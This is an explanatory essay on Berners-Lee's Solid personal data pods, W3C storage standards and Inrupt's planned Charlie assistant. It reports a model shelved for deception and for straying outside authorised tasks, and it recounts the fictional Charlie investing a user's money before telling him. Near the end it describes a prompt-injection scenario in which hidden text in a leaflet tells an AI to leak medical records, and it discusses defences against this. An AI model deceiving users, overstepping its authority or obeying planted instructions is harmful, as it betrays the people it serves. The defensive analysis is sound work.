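# Tim Berners-Lee's Solid project and personal data pods as a basis for trustworthy AI

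## How Solid separates personal data from applications

Solid is a set of open web standards for storing a person's data separately from the applications that use it. The data is kept in a pod, short for personal online data store, and the pod's owner decides which people and applications may read or change it. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web in 1989, began the project because each web application keeps its own copy of its users' data. He now argues that pods could also make personal AI trustworthy, and Inrupt, the company he co-founded to sell Solid software, is building an assistant called Charlie based on that idea.

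Suppose a runner, Maya, tracks her heart rate. The maker of her watch holds one record of it, her running app a second and perhaps her doctor a third, each behind its own login and in a format that only its own software can read. If she drops the app, she may lose years of readings. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets the web's technical standards, set up a working group in 2024 to address this problem. Its *Linked Web Storage Working Group Charter* (2024) attributes the problem to tight coupling, meaning that one company usually supplies the application, storage, login and access control together. A user who wants to change one therefore has to change them all, "sometimes at the price of all past data".

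Solid stores personal data separately from the applications that use it. Users rent storage from a company of their choice or run it at home. They log in through an identity provider, which may be a different company, and any application they allow can work on the same data.

Berners-Lee's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed Solid with outside collaborators. *Solid26*, an overview of the 2026 release, dates the start of this work to 2014. In October 2024 the project passed to the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit that Berners-Lee founded with the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt. The institute coordinates the work with support from Google's charitable arm, and the W3C Solid Community Group writes the specifications. W3C hosts the group, but the group's reports are not W3C standards.

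### One request, step by step

Suppose a new running app needs Maya's heart-rate readings for November to draw up a training plan. The process follows roughly these steps, though Solid servers in use today and W3C's newer drafts differ on some of them.

Maya first enters her WebID, a web address that identifies her. The app uses it to fetch her profile, a short and usually public document. The profile names the identity provider authorised to confirm her identity, and it can also give the address of her pod. Organisations and software can have WebIDs too, and the app Maya is using has its own.

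The app then sends Maya to her identity provider to log in. The provider returns a signed token, a short piece of data that confirms her identity, and the app never handles her password. The Solid Project's *Solid-OIDC* (2022) sets the rules for this exchange by adapting OpenID Connect, the protocol behind "sign in with Google" buttons. Anyone with write access to Maya's profile can replace the identity provider named there with their own and log in as her. Solid's rules require servers to protect that part of the profile, but most do not, according to the W3C Solid Community Group's *Solid26*, a draft guide for developers.

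Logging in proves who Maya is. It does not yet entitle the running app to fetch her data on its own account, so the app sends her pod an access request, and she decides what to allow. (The guide's editors suggest that she do this in a separate, well-tested permission manager, so that ordinary apps need not edit her rules at all.) Her approval produces an access rule, a machine-readable statement of who may do what with which data. W3C is drafting a format for such rules as part of Linked Web Storage, the standard it is deriving from Solid. In the November 2026 draft of W3C's *Linked Web Storage Protocol 1.0* (2026), the core of Maya's rule would look something like this, with the addresses shortened:

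```
"action": ["read"],
"assignee": "runapp.example/id",
"target": {
  "type": "StorageResource",
  "value": ["maya-pod.example/heart-rate/2026-11"]
},
"constraint": [
  { "leftOperand": "purpose", "operator": "eq",
    "rightOperand": "purpose.example/training-plan" },
  { "leftOperand": "dateTime", "operator": "lteq",
    "rightOperand": "2026-12-31T23:59:59Z" }
]
```

The assignee is the running app, and the target is one month's file. Both constraints must hold, so the app has to state the listed purpose and the end date must not have passed. Maya can grant an app less access than it requests. In W3C's example, an agent asks to read and create files in a folder but receives permission only to read them.

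The app needs an access token to use the rule. The first public draft of W3C's *Linked Web Storage Protocol 1.0* (31 March 2026) describes how to get one. The app requests the file without a token, and the pod's server rejects the request with status code 401 and the address of an authorization server it trusts. The app sends its signed credentials to that authorization server and receives a token that identifies the requester, the software and the pod, and includes an expiry time. W3C recommended that tokens last five minutes or less, to limit how long a thief could use a stolen one.

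Now the app repeats its request with the token attached. It is an ordinary HTTP request, of the kind a browser sends for any web page:

```
GET /heart-rate/2026-11 HTTP/1.1
Host: maya-pod.example
Authorization: Bearer eyJ0eXAi...
```

The server checks the token's signature, issuer, intended pod and expiry, then the access rule, and returns the readings with status 200. If the app also requested October's readings, it would get a 403 (forbidden) or a 404 (not found), which a server may send to hide a file's existence.

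Two weeks later Maya tires of the training plan and deletes the grant. The server must then update whatever policy it enforces. Once it does, the app's next request fails even if its token hasn't expired, because a valid token does not override the policy. W3C leaves it to the server's developers to connect the grant to the enforced policy, so Maya depends on them to do it correctly.

Most Solid servers now in use give Maya less control than this. They use Web Access Control (WAC), a simpler language in which a rule lists WebIDs and the operations allowed for each. In version 1.0, rules cannot specify purposes or end dates, and they can distinguish applications only by the web domain their code came from, which WAC's designers did not intend as identification. When an app acts in Maya's name, as Solid apps commonly do, a rule that admits Maya will generally admit the app too. Version 1.1,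 dated April 2026, adds conditions, including conditions about the application, but the Solid community knew of no implementations that spring. For now, many running pods therefore fall short of the drafts in limiting applications to what the user has allowed them to see.

Access rules also matter more in Solid than they would elsewhere. Browsers normally stop code on one site from reading data on another, but the Solid Project's *Solid Protocol* has servers switch off this safeguard because access rules are meant to do that job. If Maya sets a rule too loosely, the browser will not block the unwanted access.

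### Why two applications need the same vocabulary

A successful reply gets the readings to the app, but the app still has to make sense of them. Solid relies on linked data for this. Its underlying model, the Resource Description Framework (RDF), breaks information into statements of three parts: a thing, a property and a value. One of Maya's readings might come out as

```
reading-17   heartRate   142
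reading-17   takenAt     2026-11-04T07:12
reading-17   person      (Maya's WebID)
```

Real RDF uses a full web address instead of a short label such as "heartRate", which avoids a common source of confusion. One company's database may use "hr" for heart rate and another's may use it for hours, but a web address identifies the same property in every program that uses it. Values can also be addresses, so a reading in Maya's pod can link to a training session in her club's pod.

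RDF standardizes how data is structured, but people still have to agree on which terms to use. If a user's watch records a daily average under one vocabulary and a running app looks for single readings under another, the app won't be able to use the data even when it has permission to read it.

Pods can store even a person's name in several ways. The community group's guide lists five properties that may hold a full name, three pairs of properties for first name and surname, and eight properties for a photograph. Its editors suggest that developers try the name properties one after another and show only the WebID if all fail. Mechanisms for finding the right file in a pod also vary. The group has two of its own, developers have built many others, and the guide does not choose among them. Heart-rate data is harder to standardize than a name because it also involves units, sampling intervals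 and measuring devices.

W3C has excluded new data formats from the scope of its working group. It published a first Linked Web Storage vocabulary on 14 July 2026 (CADE, *W3C publishes first draft of Linked Web Storage Vocabulary*, 2026), but this covers the terms used by the protocol itself. The makers of watches and health software still have to agree on a format for data such as heart-rate readings. They could have done so without pods, but most had little reason to.

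### What an access rule cannot prevent

An access rule controls only requests to the pod, so it can't restrict what the app does with data it has already received. The company behind the app can keep November's readings, combine them with data from elsewhere, sell them or train a model on them. When Maya deletes her grant, the pod blocks the app's further requests, but copies already made remain.

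Solid's developers have proposed usage policies as a partial remedy. These policies state what a recipient may do with the data, and are attached to the data or to the grant. They are usually written in the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a W3C vocabulary for permissions and duties. The constraints in Maya's rule come from ODRL. A server that supports W3C's access profile must handle five kinds of constraint: the application making the request, the file's format, the type of resource, the date and the purpose. It can check the first four against the request, the file and the clock. For purpose, it can only compare what the requester declares with what the rule allows, so it accepts a false declaration that matches the rule. A purpose constraint therefore gives Maya a record she could later use to show what the company had agreed to, but it does not stop the company from breaking that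 agreement. The Solid26 overview promises guidance on recording usage controls with ODRL and describes it as early-stage.

Legal rights can cover copies of data that access rules can't control. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, Maya can withdraw her consent and require the company to erase her data, unless it has another legal ground for holding it. Regulators can fine a company that refuses, but only if someone finds out that the copy exists and the company is within a regulator's reach. Removing the readings' influence from a trained model is also much harder than erasing them from a database.

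The company that hosts a pod can usually read its data if it has access to the machine, and so can an intruder who takes over the server. Solid servers should encrypt their connections, which protects data in transit from eavesdroppers, but a server needs readable data to do everything the protocol requires. To edit an RDF document, for example, it finds the statements that the application wants to replace, removes them and inserts new ones. Encrypting the disk does little to stop the company or an intruder from reading the data while the company holds the key.

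Maya could encrypt her readings before uploading them, so that the host could not read them. The host would also be unable to search them or edit parts of them. She would have to give a key to every application she uses and change keys when she stops using one, and she would lose her data if she lost the key. Encryption also would not protect her data from the running app, which needs readable figures to plan her training. Running the server at home removes the outside host, but Maya would then have to administer the server herself, which few people will want to do.

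### Where the standard stands

For years Solid was a family of documents at different stages, with no single version to build on. Solid26, which the Open Data Institute scheduled for launch at the end of April 2026, is the first of a planned series of annual releases. It specifies Solid Protocol 0.11.0 and WAC 1.0.0, both from May 2024, together with the login specification from March 2022 and a WebID draft from 2014. The Open Data Institute's *Announcing Solid26* describes the result as "a stable foundation, not a finished product". That seems fair, since no open-source Solid server supports the token procedure that the login specification recommends, and some servers lack the editing method that the protocol requires.

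Solid has a more expressive access language besides WAC, called Access Control Policy (ACP), and the choice between them caused a dispute. The protocol requires servers to support at least one and applications to support both. Early drafts of the Solid26 guide listed ACP, but the editors switched to WAC after a March 2026 survey found 13 server implementations of WAC against 4 of ACP, 11 services against 1, and 19 client implementations against 4. Christoph Braun (2026), one of the editors, described the dispute in *On Solid26 (WAC|ACP)*, a message to the community group. Berners-Lee had argued for recommending the two on equal terms. Braun replied that the group had already agreed to pick one, and urged members not to obstruct the decision. The draft guide recommends WAC and mentions ACP as an alternative. In late June, the guide was still missing from *Solid Technical Reports*, the W3C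 Solid Community Group's public list of its specifications.

Developers who build on Solid26 will have some of their work to redo. Linked Web Storage takes Solid Protocol 0.11 as an input, but the Solid26 overview expects it to cover only a subset of Solid's functions and to break compatibility in places. The November draft shows where:

- In Solid, a file's address reveals which folder holds it. In Linked Web Storage the address and the folder are independent, and applications should not infer one from the other.
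- A Solid application can choose the address of a new file, and the server will create any missing folders on the way. Under the W3C draft the server assigns the address, and the application must create each folder separately.
- Solid servers edit RDF documents with a format called N3 Patch. W3C requires JSON Patch, which mainstream web developers are likelier to know.
- Solid uses WebIDs and its own adaptation of OpenID Connect. W3C also provides for SAML 2.0, a login standard common in large organisations, and for identifiers that users sign themselves.

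An app that chooses the address where it saves Maya's readings would therefore fail on a server that follows only the W3C draft.

The basic operations (creating, reading, updating and deleting a file) look fairly settled, and so does the format of access requests and grants. Other parts changed considerably between March and November. W3C moved the rules on login and tokens from the main document to a separate profile, which is also still a draft. It also added a way to move files between folders. This is useful but risky, because servers often attach permissions to folders. If Maya moves a file, she may change who can read it without editing any permissions.

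The timetable has slipped by more than a year. W3C planned a first public draft for March 2025 and a finished standard for 8 September 2026, the day the working group's charter expired. In August 2026 the group was preparing to ask for an extension of about four months. According to its minutes (W3C, 2026), a new charter would start in November 2026 or, more likely, January or February 2027, and a Candidate Recommendation (the stage at which W3C invites developers to test a near-final text) would follow a month later. W3C's proposed charter, *Linked Web Storage Working Group Charter* (2026), went out for review on 7 September. The original schedule allowed six months from Candidate Recommendation to finished standard, and the old charter required at least two independent implementations of every feature, so the standard looks unlikely to be finished before the second half of 2027.

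The 23 November draft still has a blank section on portability, where W3C intends to explain how a user can switch storage providers.

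## Why Berners-Lee says trustworthy AI depends on control of personal data

The argument connecting pods with AI is older than ChatGPT. In *Charlie works for Bob*, Berners-Lee (2017) imagined a man named Bob who is fed up with assistants such as Alexa and Siri because they all seem to work for somebody else. Bob gets his own AI, Charlie, and when he asks who it works for, it answers, "Legally, ethically and algorithmically, I work for you, Bob." One morning, Charlie offers to lengthen Bob's workout because a meeting has moved, dismisses some offers for his art that aren't worthwhile after fees, and proposes a menu for his vegan relatives, with a recipe it worked out by studying a chef's cookbooks. It also mentions that it has just invested a little in a start-up so that Bob will have something in common with his mother-in-law.

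Berners-Lee did not define the three adverbs. A natural reading is that Charlie's maker would have a legal duty towards Bob, codes of conduct would cover what the law leaves out, and the software would work only towards Bob's goals.

Berners-Lee then described a loop in which Bob trusts Charlie because it works for him, so he gives it his financial, health and social data. Charlie does a better job with this data, and Bob trusts it more. Berners-Lee expected the service to improve because combining data from different parts of a person's life gives new insights. Facebook already drew such insights about its members, but for its own use.

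Bob needs to get his data before the loop can start. Berners-Lee saw three ways this could happen: Bob gets angry and demands the data, regulations grant it to him, or a new architecture makes it his from the beginning. Solid is an attempt at the third. In 2017, pods were one possible way to start the loop, and Bob's trust depended on whom Charlie worked for.

The loop shows how trust could grow, but trust would grow the same way in an assistant that didn't deserve it. Charlie saves Bob 12% on the food for his relatives, and an assistant that took a commission from the supermarket might do that too. With more data, it would get better at both saving him money and steering his choices. Bob sees what the assistant recommends but seldom what it passed over, so he can learn little from good service about whether it is acting in his interest.

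In a 2023 update to the essay, Berners-Lee added that large language models had made Charlie's fluent conversation possible. He also mentioned Inflection AI's chatbot Pi, which could discuss people's personal problems but had no access to their data. His order of reasoning stayed the same. In a podcast interview that February, he said that if Charlie really worked for him, he would "trust [it] with all my data" (Taylor, 2023, *The inventor of the web says we’ll all have a personal ChatGPT-style*).

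### From an attention economy to a memory economy

By 2025 Berners-Lee was presenting Charlie as a way to avoid repeating the history of social media. His publisher ran a piece titled *Tim Berners-Lee on why we shouldn’t be afraid of AI* to accompany his 2025 memoir, *This Is for Everyone*. In it, he contrasted the attention economy, in which companies design technology to hold people's attention for advertisers, with the "intention economy" he hopes for, in which technology helps people do what they set out to do.

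His company, Inrupt, has since added a third term, warning of a "memory economy" in *Charlie Makes an Appearance* (2026), an account of a session at the SXSW London festival that June. Social platforms learned enough about people to predict their clicks, but an AI assistant can learn far more because its users tell it about their money, health and relationships. The company that holds this memory could use it to manipulate them. John Bruce, who co-founded Inrupt with Berners-Lee, called this "way worse" than the attention economy.

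The memory also makes an AI system harder to leave. According to Inrupt's *Unlocking AI’s Full Potential with Customer Centricity* (2025), people who tell one AI system more about themselves get better recommendations, but only inside that system, and they lose the benefit if they switch. This is Bob's loop, but with the AI company holding the data.

The lock-in argument is sound, though limited. Inrupt's evidence that the public shares its worry is weaker. It cites a Pew finding that half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI in their daily lives, up from 37% in 2021, and an Edelman finding that 49% reject the growing use of AI while 17% embrace it. Inrupt concludes that people object mainly to who controls the technology, but neither finding shows this, since people may equally fear for their jobs or dislike wrong answers.

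Inrupt also has a commercial interest. It tells businesses that AI platforms will come between them and their customers, and it plans to offer Charlie through banks, telecoms companies and retailers that buy its software. Those companies will have their own interests. In *Sir Tim Berners-Lee doesn’t think AI will destroy the web*, Berners-Lee told Patel (2025) that doctors and lawyers must serve the client's best interests, not those of whoever pays them. The same test applies to Charlie if a bank pays for it and a customer asks it about mortgages.

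### Is control of data necessary, sufficient or merely helpful?

Berners-Lee makes two separate claims, that an AI agent must be loyal to its user and that the user must control the data. Either condition can hold without the other. A lawyer can be loyal to a client and still keep the client's file in her own cabinet. A user who keeps all their data in a pod may give access to an agent whose maker earns commission on insurance sales.

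In the piece that accompanied the memoir, Berners-Lee made his clearest statement on data, writing that a personal AI needs access to people's data to be "truly effective", "but for it to be trustworthy, we must have ultimate control". He treats control as necessary for trust, but does not call it sufficient. He wrote that AI agents "can become trusted partners" with data sovereignty as a foundation, but also asked for further safeguards against AI that escapes human control. In a *Financial Times* article quoted in Inrupt's *The Web’s Inventor on Building AI That Benefits Everyone* (2025), he treated loyalty as a separate task, writing that "we need to make sure these agents really work for you". Bruce came closer to calling control sufficient when he said in 2025 that the "secret" to enjoying agents without surrendering choice "is that you keep your data under your control".

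The claim about access is the easiest to accept. When Patel brought up the delivery company DoorDash, Berners-Lee pointed out that it knows only what customers order through it. An agent that also recorded a customer's orders from competitors could give better advice on what to eat. But the customer could get much of this benefit without a pod, by connecting their accounts to a commercial assistant.

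The claim that trustworthy AI requires people to control their personal data is harder to defend, and Berners-Lee's favourite comparison counts against it. In the Guardian's *Why I gave the world wide web away for free* (2025), he wrote that Charlie would work for its user as a doctor or lawyer does, under law, regulation and codes of conduct. Yet doctors keep their patients' records, and patients trust them because doctors can lose their licences or be sued.

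A looser meaning of "ultimate control" would fit the comparison better, since patients can usually get a copy of their records, move to another doctor and object to some disclosures. Berners-Lee has used both meanings. When Patel asked where personal AI should end up, he replied that people should be "totally in control" of their data, with the data and the AI on their own devices. Later in the interview he accepted that Solid users have to trust the company that hosts their pod, much as Apple's customers trust iCloud. He said the difference is that a pod host stores the data in a standard, interoperable way.

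By June 2026, Berners-Lee was describing a Charlie that would decide which information to send to tools such as ChatGPT or Claude and "tweak" personal details so that they could not identify the user (AFP, *Tim Berners-Lee calls for AI to preserve 'original values' of web*, 2026). This user withholds data because she doesn't trust the model that answers her, whereas Bob in the 2017 essay hands over everything because he trusts the AI. Control over her data reduces how much she has to trust the model, but she still relies on it for a good answer and on Charlie for the filtering.

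### When the data changes hands and when the model misbehaves

The sale of Character.AI, a service whose users talk with AI companions, supports Berners-Lee's argument that trustworthy AI depends on control of personal data. The company announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. User data will move with the service, but the accounts and data of under-18s will not, Character.AI wrote in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*.

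Adults who confided in a companion may thus have their conversations end up with a company they never chose, even if the companion behaves exactly as before. If the chats had been in pods, users could have cut off the buyer and taken their history to another service. But a buyer who took over the application's web identity could have kept using its permission until users deleted that permission. Character.AI could also have kept copies, because its software has to read a conversation to reply. Companies that host pods can go bankrupt too.

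A second case from the autumn of 2026 concerns a model's behaviour rather than data storage. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, and its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to Reuters (September 2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. If Bob gave such a model access to his pod, it could still deceive him about what it had done there. His access rules would limit the damage by keeping it out of files he had not opened to it and letting him dismiss it, but they would not make it honest. Charlie's promise to work for Bob "algorithmically" depends on how developers train and test models, which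 a pod does not affect.

Attackers can also turn a well-behaved agent against its user. Le Hegaret (2026), in *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era*, warns that an agent with private data may encounter malicious instructions in the ordinary text of a web page and leak that data. Bob's loop makes this risk worse because the more data about his life he connects for Charlie to use, the more a single successful attack can expose.

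These cases show that control of data is not enough. The Character.AI sale shows why that control matters, but the attorneys general tried to protect the same users through the law.

### Could the law secure trust without pods?

A legislature could require AI companies to put a user's interests ahead of their own, as lawyers must. That would address loyalty more directly than any rule about storage. *User Agents* (Yasskin and Capadisli, 2026) suggests what such a law might contain, listing protection, honesty and loyalty as duties to the user. The note covers browsers and generative AI systems that act on websites for a person. W3C's architecture group published it, but neither W3C nor its members have endorsed it. Loyalty includes letting users switch or take their data elsewhere, according to W3C's *TAG Note explained* (2026). A law that enforced these duties would deliver much of what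 Berners-Lee wants from pods.

Data protection law already gives people some control over their personal data. Europeans can ask a company to erase their data or give them a copy. Their right to move data to a competitor is narrower, covering what they provided but generally not what the company inferred. Those inferences are the part of an assistant's memory that Inrupt worries about most. A pod would not automatically contain them either, unless the agent had to write them there.

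Berners-Lee's best reply is that laws mostly apply after the harm is done, and only if someone notices it. A biased recommendation is hard to detect, and Bob cannot sue over a cheaper mortgage that Charlie never mentioned. With a pod, he can limit what an agent learns in the first place, and he keeps the agent's memory when he stops using it. Being able to leave with everything gives a company a reason to stay loyal to its users, because it can get away with serving them a little worse if they would lose years of memory by leaving.

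Under this defence, control is a way to punish disloyalty and need not be a precondition for trust. The comparison with doctors doesn't undermine this defence, since patients can have their records sent to a new doctor. But it works only if a rival agent can read the memory, which requires companies to agree on common formats. Berners-Lee told Patel he could not see market forces alone making systems interoperable, and noted that the historian Yuval Noah Harari had suggested regulation to achieve this. Pods and the law may therefore depend on each other.

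### Regulation and a W3C for AI

Berners-Lee has called for regulation with varying confidence. In the Guardian in September 2025 he wrote that the time to decide how to govern AI "was yesterday", and that policymakers must not spend another decade catching up as they had with social media. Six weeks later he sounded less sure, telling Patel it was hard to know what to regulate because AI was changing so fast. He said the worry might be jobs in one industry, then another, then superintelligence. In June 2026 he again told AFP that AI would benefit from regulation. Apart from the comparison with doctors and lawyers, he has said little about what the rules should require.

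He has also called for AI developers to work together, and points to two institutions as examples. One is CERN, the European physics laboratory where he invented the web. A CERN for AI would bring leading researchers together in a neutral, non-profit institution to build guardrails and keep powerful systems contained. The other is W3C, which he founded and where competing companies agree on shared standards. He told AFP that AI has nothing like W3C and that its developers miss out on the benefits of collaboration.

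Berners-Lee says browser makers joined W3C because he persuaded them that one web would grow quickly while several incompatible ones would die. AI companies have less reason to agree, because a chatbot can succeed without working with its rivals. When Patel asked whether anyone could bring these companies together to accept constraints, Berners-Lee said he didn't see it happening.

Agents that use websites may be an exception, since they all depend on the same web. Le Hegaret, W3C's vice-president for technical strategy, wants AI companies and the rest of the web to work out at W3C how agents should behave. His October 2026 paper is a non-binding basis for discussion. According to KIberblick's *W3C will Regeln für KI-Agenten im Web* (2026), a German summary, he proposes an Agentic Web Working Group on security, privacy and the identity of agents. Under his proposals, people would give real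 consent before an agent does anything consequential, and could see what it has done, undo it where possible and withdraw its authority. Payments would have spending limits and receipts. W3C's privacy reviews would also cover agents' memory, and one idea is an incognito mode in which an agent remembers nothing.

Some of these proposals cover more than control of data. Bob's Charlie invested in a start-up and told him afterwards, and no rule about reading his files would have prevented that. Le Hegaret's principles would probably have required it to ask first. Le Hegaret also warns against asking too often, because people who must approve every step soon stop reading the requests.

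The proposed group would cover only part of what Berners-Lee wants. It would set standards for how agents deal with websites and users, but companies could ignore them. It would not cover the training and containment of powerful models, which he would give to a laboratory like CERN. In *Reflections from TPAC 2026*, de Vries (2026) reported "broad consensus" at W3C's annual meeting for forming the group.

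## How the Charlie assistant would use a pod

Inrupt plans for Charlie to sit between a person's pod and language models run by other companies, such as ChatGPT and Claude. In June 2026, Inrupt said Charlie would find the data in the pod relevant to a question, remove whatever identifies the user, and alter the remaining details before sending them to the model. Bruce's (2026) article for bankers, *Charlie*, adds a consent screen that the user sees before any data leaves.

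Inrupt does not appear to have released Charlie yet. Inrupt (2026) called it "here now" in January, but in the June post it wrote "Charlie is coming", and Inrupt's product page, *Meet Charlie*, invited people to sign up for a chance to test it early. Inrupt's *Release Notes* (2026) for its pod server, which run to 12 October, list new ways for AI agents to search and read pods but do not mention Charlie. On 2 December Inrupt's blog still featured a July post about Charlie and had no news of a launch.

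### What Charlie would send for one question

Suppose Maya, the runner, has started taking propranolol for migraines. She asks Charlie why her heart rate no longer goes above 142 beats per minute on hard runs and how she should train for a half-marathon. Charlie selects her recent readings, prescription, age, race date and home town (because hills make a run harder), and ignores her bank statements. The values below are invented, but the way Charlie handles them follows Inrupt's description.

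| Detail | In Maya's pod | Sent to the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Maya Holm | nothing |
| Date of birth | 9 May 1991 | mid-thirties |
| Town | Todmorden | Skipton |
| Race | 18 April 2027 | a half-marathon in spring |
| Highest heart rate | 142 | 141 |
| Medicine | propranolol, 160 mg a day | propranolol, 160 mg a day |

Charlie can easily replace the town with Skipton, another hilly town in northern England, because the training advice would hardly change. The dose has to stay as it is. Propranolol slows the heart more at higher doses, so if Charlie changed 160 mg to 40 mg, the model might attribute Maya's low readings to something else. If she asked what to do about a missed tablet, a false dose could be dangerous. Obfuscation is therefore hardest to use for medical details, which are among those Maya would most like to hide.

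Charlie could also choose the wrong data to send. Propranolol can trigger severe attacks in people with asthma, so if Maya's pod holds an old asthma diagnosis, Charlie needs to send it even though she asked about running. In July, Inrupt added a search service to its server that finds documents by keyword and by similarity of meaning. This service could help choose the data, though Inrupt has not said that Charlie uses it, and it might still rank a note about a childhood inhaler low for a question about heart rate. Mistakes would have mattered less in Berners-Lee's 2025 demonstration. Charlie used a person's exercise data to recommend running shoes, according to Tech Times' *Charlie AI Assistant Puts Users First With Privacy-Focused AI* (2026).

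Inrupt's description covers only the outgoing message. If the model suggests a route near Skipton, Charlie also has to turn the answer back into one for Todmorden.

### Why altered details can still identify someone

Removing Maya's name leaves the combination of facts about her intact. Suppose the altered town still places her in a region with 500,000 adults. If one in ten is in their mid-thirties, one in fifty is training for a half-marathon and one in a hundred takes propranolol, and these facts are independent, about ten people fit. Somebody with a list of race entrants and a few of Maya's other conversations could probably identify her.

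If Maya signs in to ChatGPT with her own account, OpenAI knows who is asking, no matter what Charlie removes from the text. Inrupt has not explained whose account Charlie would use.

Apple already strips identifying information from the queries it passes to OpenAI. 9to5Mac reported that Bruce Schneier, Inrupt's chief of security architecture, called Apple's privacy system "pretty impressive" but warned that for some data "you're stuck with OpenAI's rules". The same limit would apply to whatever Charlie sends.

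Personal details also appear in ordinary prose, where software cannot delete them as easily as a name in a labelled field. In an example from Stanford University lecture slides, a journalist pastes into ChatGPT what a mother has told him, and the text mixes information about him, her, her children and another person. According to the slides, even GPT-4o, a 2024 model, could not remove personal information properly. Newer models should be better at this, but also at working out who a text is about, and the company receiving Maya's question has those models too.

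Bruce nevertheless promises bankers that the AI platform will get "nothing it can use to profile or track the person". Nobody outside Inrupt can check this strong claim, because the company has published neither the rules by which Charlie would alter details nor any test of whether the results protect people. In Inrupt's *The feature that makes Charlie “the most interesting thing in tech”* (2026), Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic* who interviewed the founders on stage, described the feature more cautiously, as a trade-off between privacy and the quality of the answer.

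A useful test would measure both sides of that trade-off. Testers could give a strong model a few hundred altered questions and a list of candidates, then count how often it picked the right person. Doctors or financial advisers could then compare the answers to the altered questions with answers based on the true data.

### What a privacy guarantee would cost

Differential privacy, a mathematical standard for adding randomness to data, makes the trade-off exact. Inrupt has not said that Charlie uses it. A procedure meets the standard if no output is more than e^ε times likelier with one person's true data than with any alternative:

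```
P(output | true data)  ≤  e^ε × P(output | any alternative data)
```

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy. When ε is zero, any given output is equally likely whatever the truth is, so it reveals nothing about the person.

Suppose Charlie answers yes or no to whether Maya takes propranolol, truthfully with probability 3/4 and falsely with probability 1/4. Charlie then reports "yes" with probability 3/4 if she takes the drug and 1/4 if she doesn't. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. An observer who thought there was a 10% chance that she takes the drug would raise it to 25% after seeing a "yes", which leaves Maya a good deal of deniability.

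The protection weakens with repetition. If Charlie makes a fresh random choice for each of five questions and reports "yes" every time, the ratio is 3^5 = 243, and the same observer's estimate rises from 10% to 96%.

Charlie could make the random choice once and stick to it, which would keep the ratio at 3 for that fact. But if Charlie always says Skipton, gives the same false age and shifts the race by the same week, the AI company can recognise the same customer in every conversation and build a profile of her. If Charlie picks a new town each time, the towns will cluster around the real one. Related facts can also reveal what Charlie disguises. If her heart rate suddenly stops rising above 142, the company might infer that she takes a beta blocker, whatever Charlie reports about her tablets.

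The randomness also makes the answer less reliable. In a survey of 10,000 people, false reports largely cancel out and the researcher can correct the total. Maya is asking about one person, so there are no other reports to offset a false one, and the model would base its advice on the wrong medication a quarter of the time. Differential privacy is therefore much easier to use for statistics and for training models than for personal advice. Informal obfuscation of the kind Inrupt describes can give better answers, but nobody can say how much privacy it provides.

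### Bringing the model to the pod

Maya could avoid the problem by not sending her data to a commercial model. *Toward Trustworthy Personal AI*, a paper by Spadea, Carta and colleagues for a May 2026 workshop, proposes a "Sovereign Agentic Web" in which a small language model runs on the user's device. Software works out the subject of a question, fills in a query template and fetches only the matching statements from the pod, so a question about money does not bring up health records. It then ranks the statements by date or relevance, because small models can handle only a limited amount of text. When the user accepts or rejects a suggestion, the system saves what it has inferred to the pod.

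Bruce says Charlie will learn as much about a customer as any AI platform does, but keep everything it learns in the customer's pod.

A model small enough for a phone or laptop will usually give worse answers than the largest commercial ones. Spadea and colleagues try to improve it through federated learning, in which each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes to be combined with those from other devices. Because these changes can reveal something about the data, the system limits their size and adds random noise to satisfy a slightly looser form of differential privacy, but the paper gives no value for ε, so the strength of the protection is unknown.

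The results so far concern the training method. In predicting financial distress from a US survey, the federated model had an F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, of 42.2%. A model trained on all the data in one place scored 42.4%, and models trained on a single state's data averaged 33.3%. The federated model was somewhat worse at ranking people by risk, with 71.4% against 74.1% on the usual measure. In a separate test of recommendations, small language models trained this way had more than four times the F1 score of earlier methods.

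Spadea and colleagues ran these evaluations before fully integrating their software with Solid, and the financial test used simulated pods. The results are decent evidence that people can train a shared model without pooling their records. It is still unclear whether a small model with access to a real pod would advise Maya as well as ChatGPT would with blurred data, and that is probably the more important question for Charlie's future.

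### When a document gives the agent orders

Keeping the model at home does not protect it from the malicious instructions that Le Hegaret warned about. These attacks, called prompt injection, work because language models receive instructions and information as the same kind of text and can treat information as instructions. Beretta, Carlock and Pease warn that such attacks can enter through the tools that connect agents to outside data and services.

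Suppose Maya saves a race organiser's leaflet in her pod, and it contains hidden instructions for any AI reading it to include her medical records in its next message. An agent that follows them can leak any data it has access to, which would be only some heart-rate data if it can read just her running folder. If it can read the whole pod, it may leak everything from her bank statements to her doctor's letters, and every request it makes to the pod will look properly authorised.

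Outside agents connect to Inrupt's server through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for linking language models to data and tools. According to Inrupt's *MCP Service*, an agent can request access to a file or folder, check whether it has permission, and read what the user has approved, but it cannot change anything. Revoking permission takes effect immediately. The user approves requests in a separate application, as Inrupt's *Integrating an AI Agent with ESS using MCP* explains, so text that misleads the agent cannot make it approve its own request.

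These limits suit an agent with one job, such as a lender's assistant that needs three bank statements. Charlie needs much wider access because it has to search data from Maya's whole life for whatever is relevant. Maya could catch a leak on the consent screen, such as a doctor's letter among the running data, but she would have to read the screen carefully every time. A more reliable design would have ordinary software with fixed rules decide which kinds of data may leave for which kinds of question, and let the language model choose only within those limits. In *Privacy for Agentic AI*, Schneier says that making personal agents work will take "an extraordinary amount of trust in the system", and that protections have to be there from the beginning.

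### Whom Charlie would work for

Inrupt promises consumers on its product page an agent "entirely on your side". Writing for banking readers, Bruce asked whom Charlie works for and answered, "Both the bank and the consumer," whereas Berners-Lee's 2017 version of Charlie worked only for Bob.

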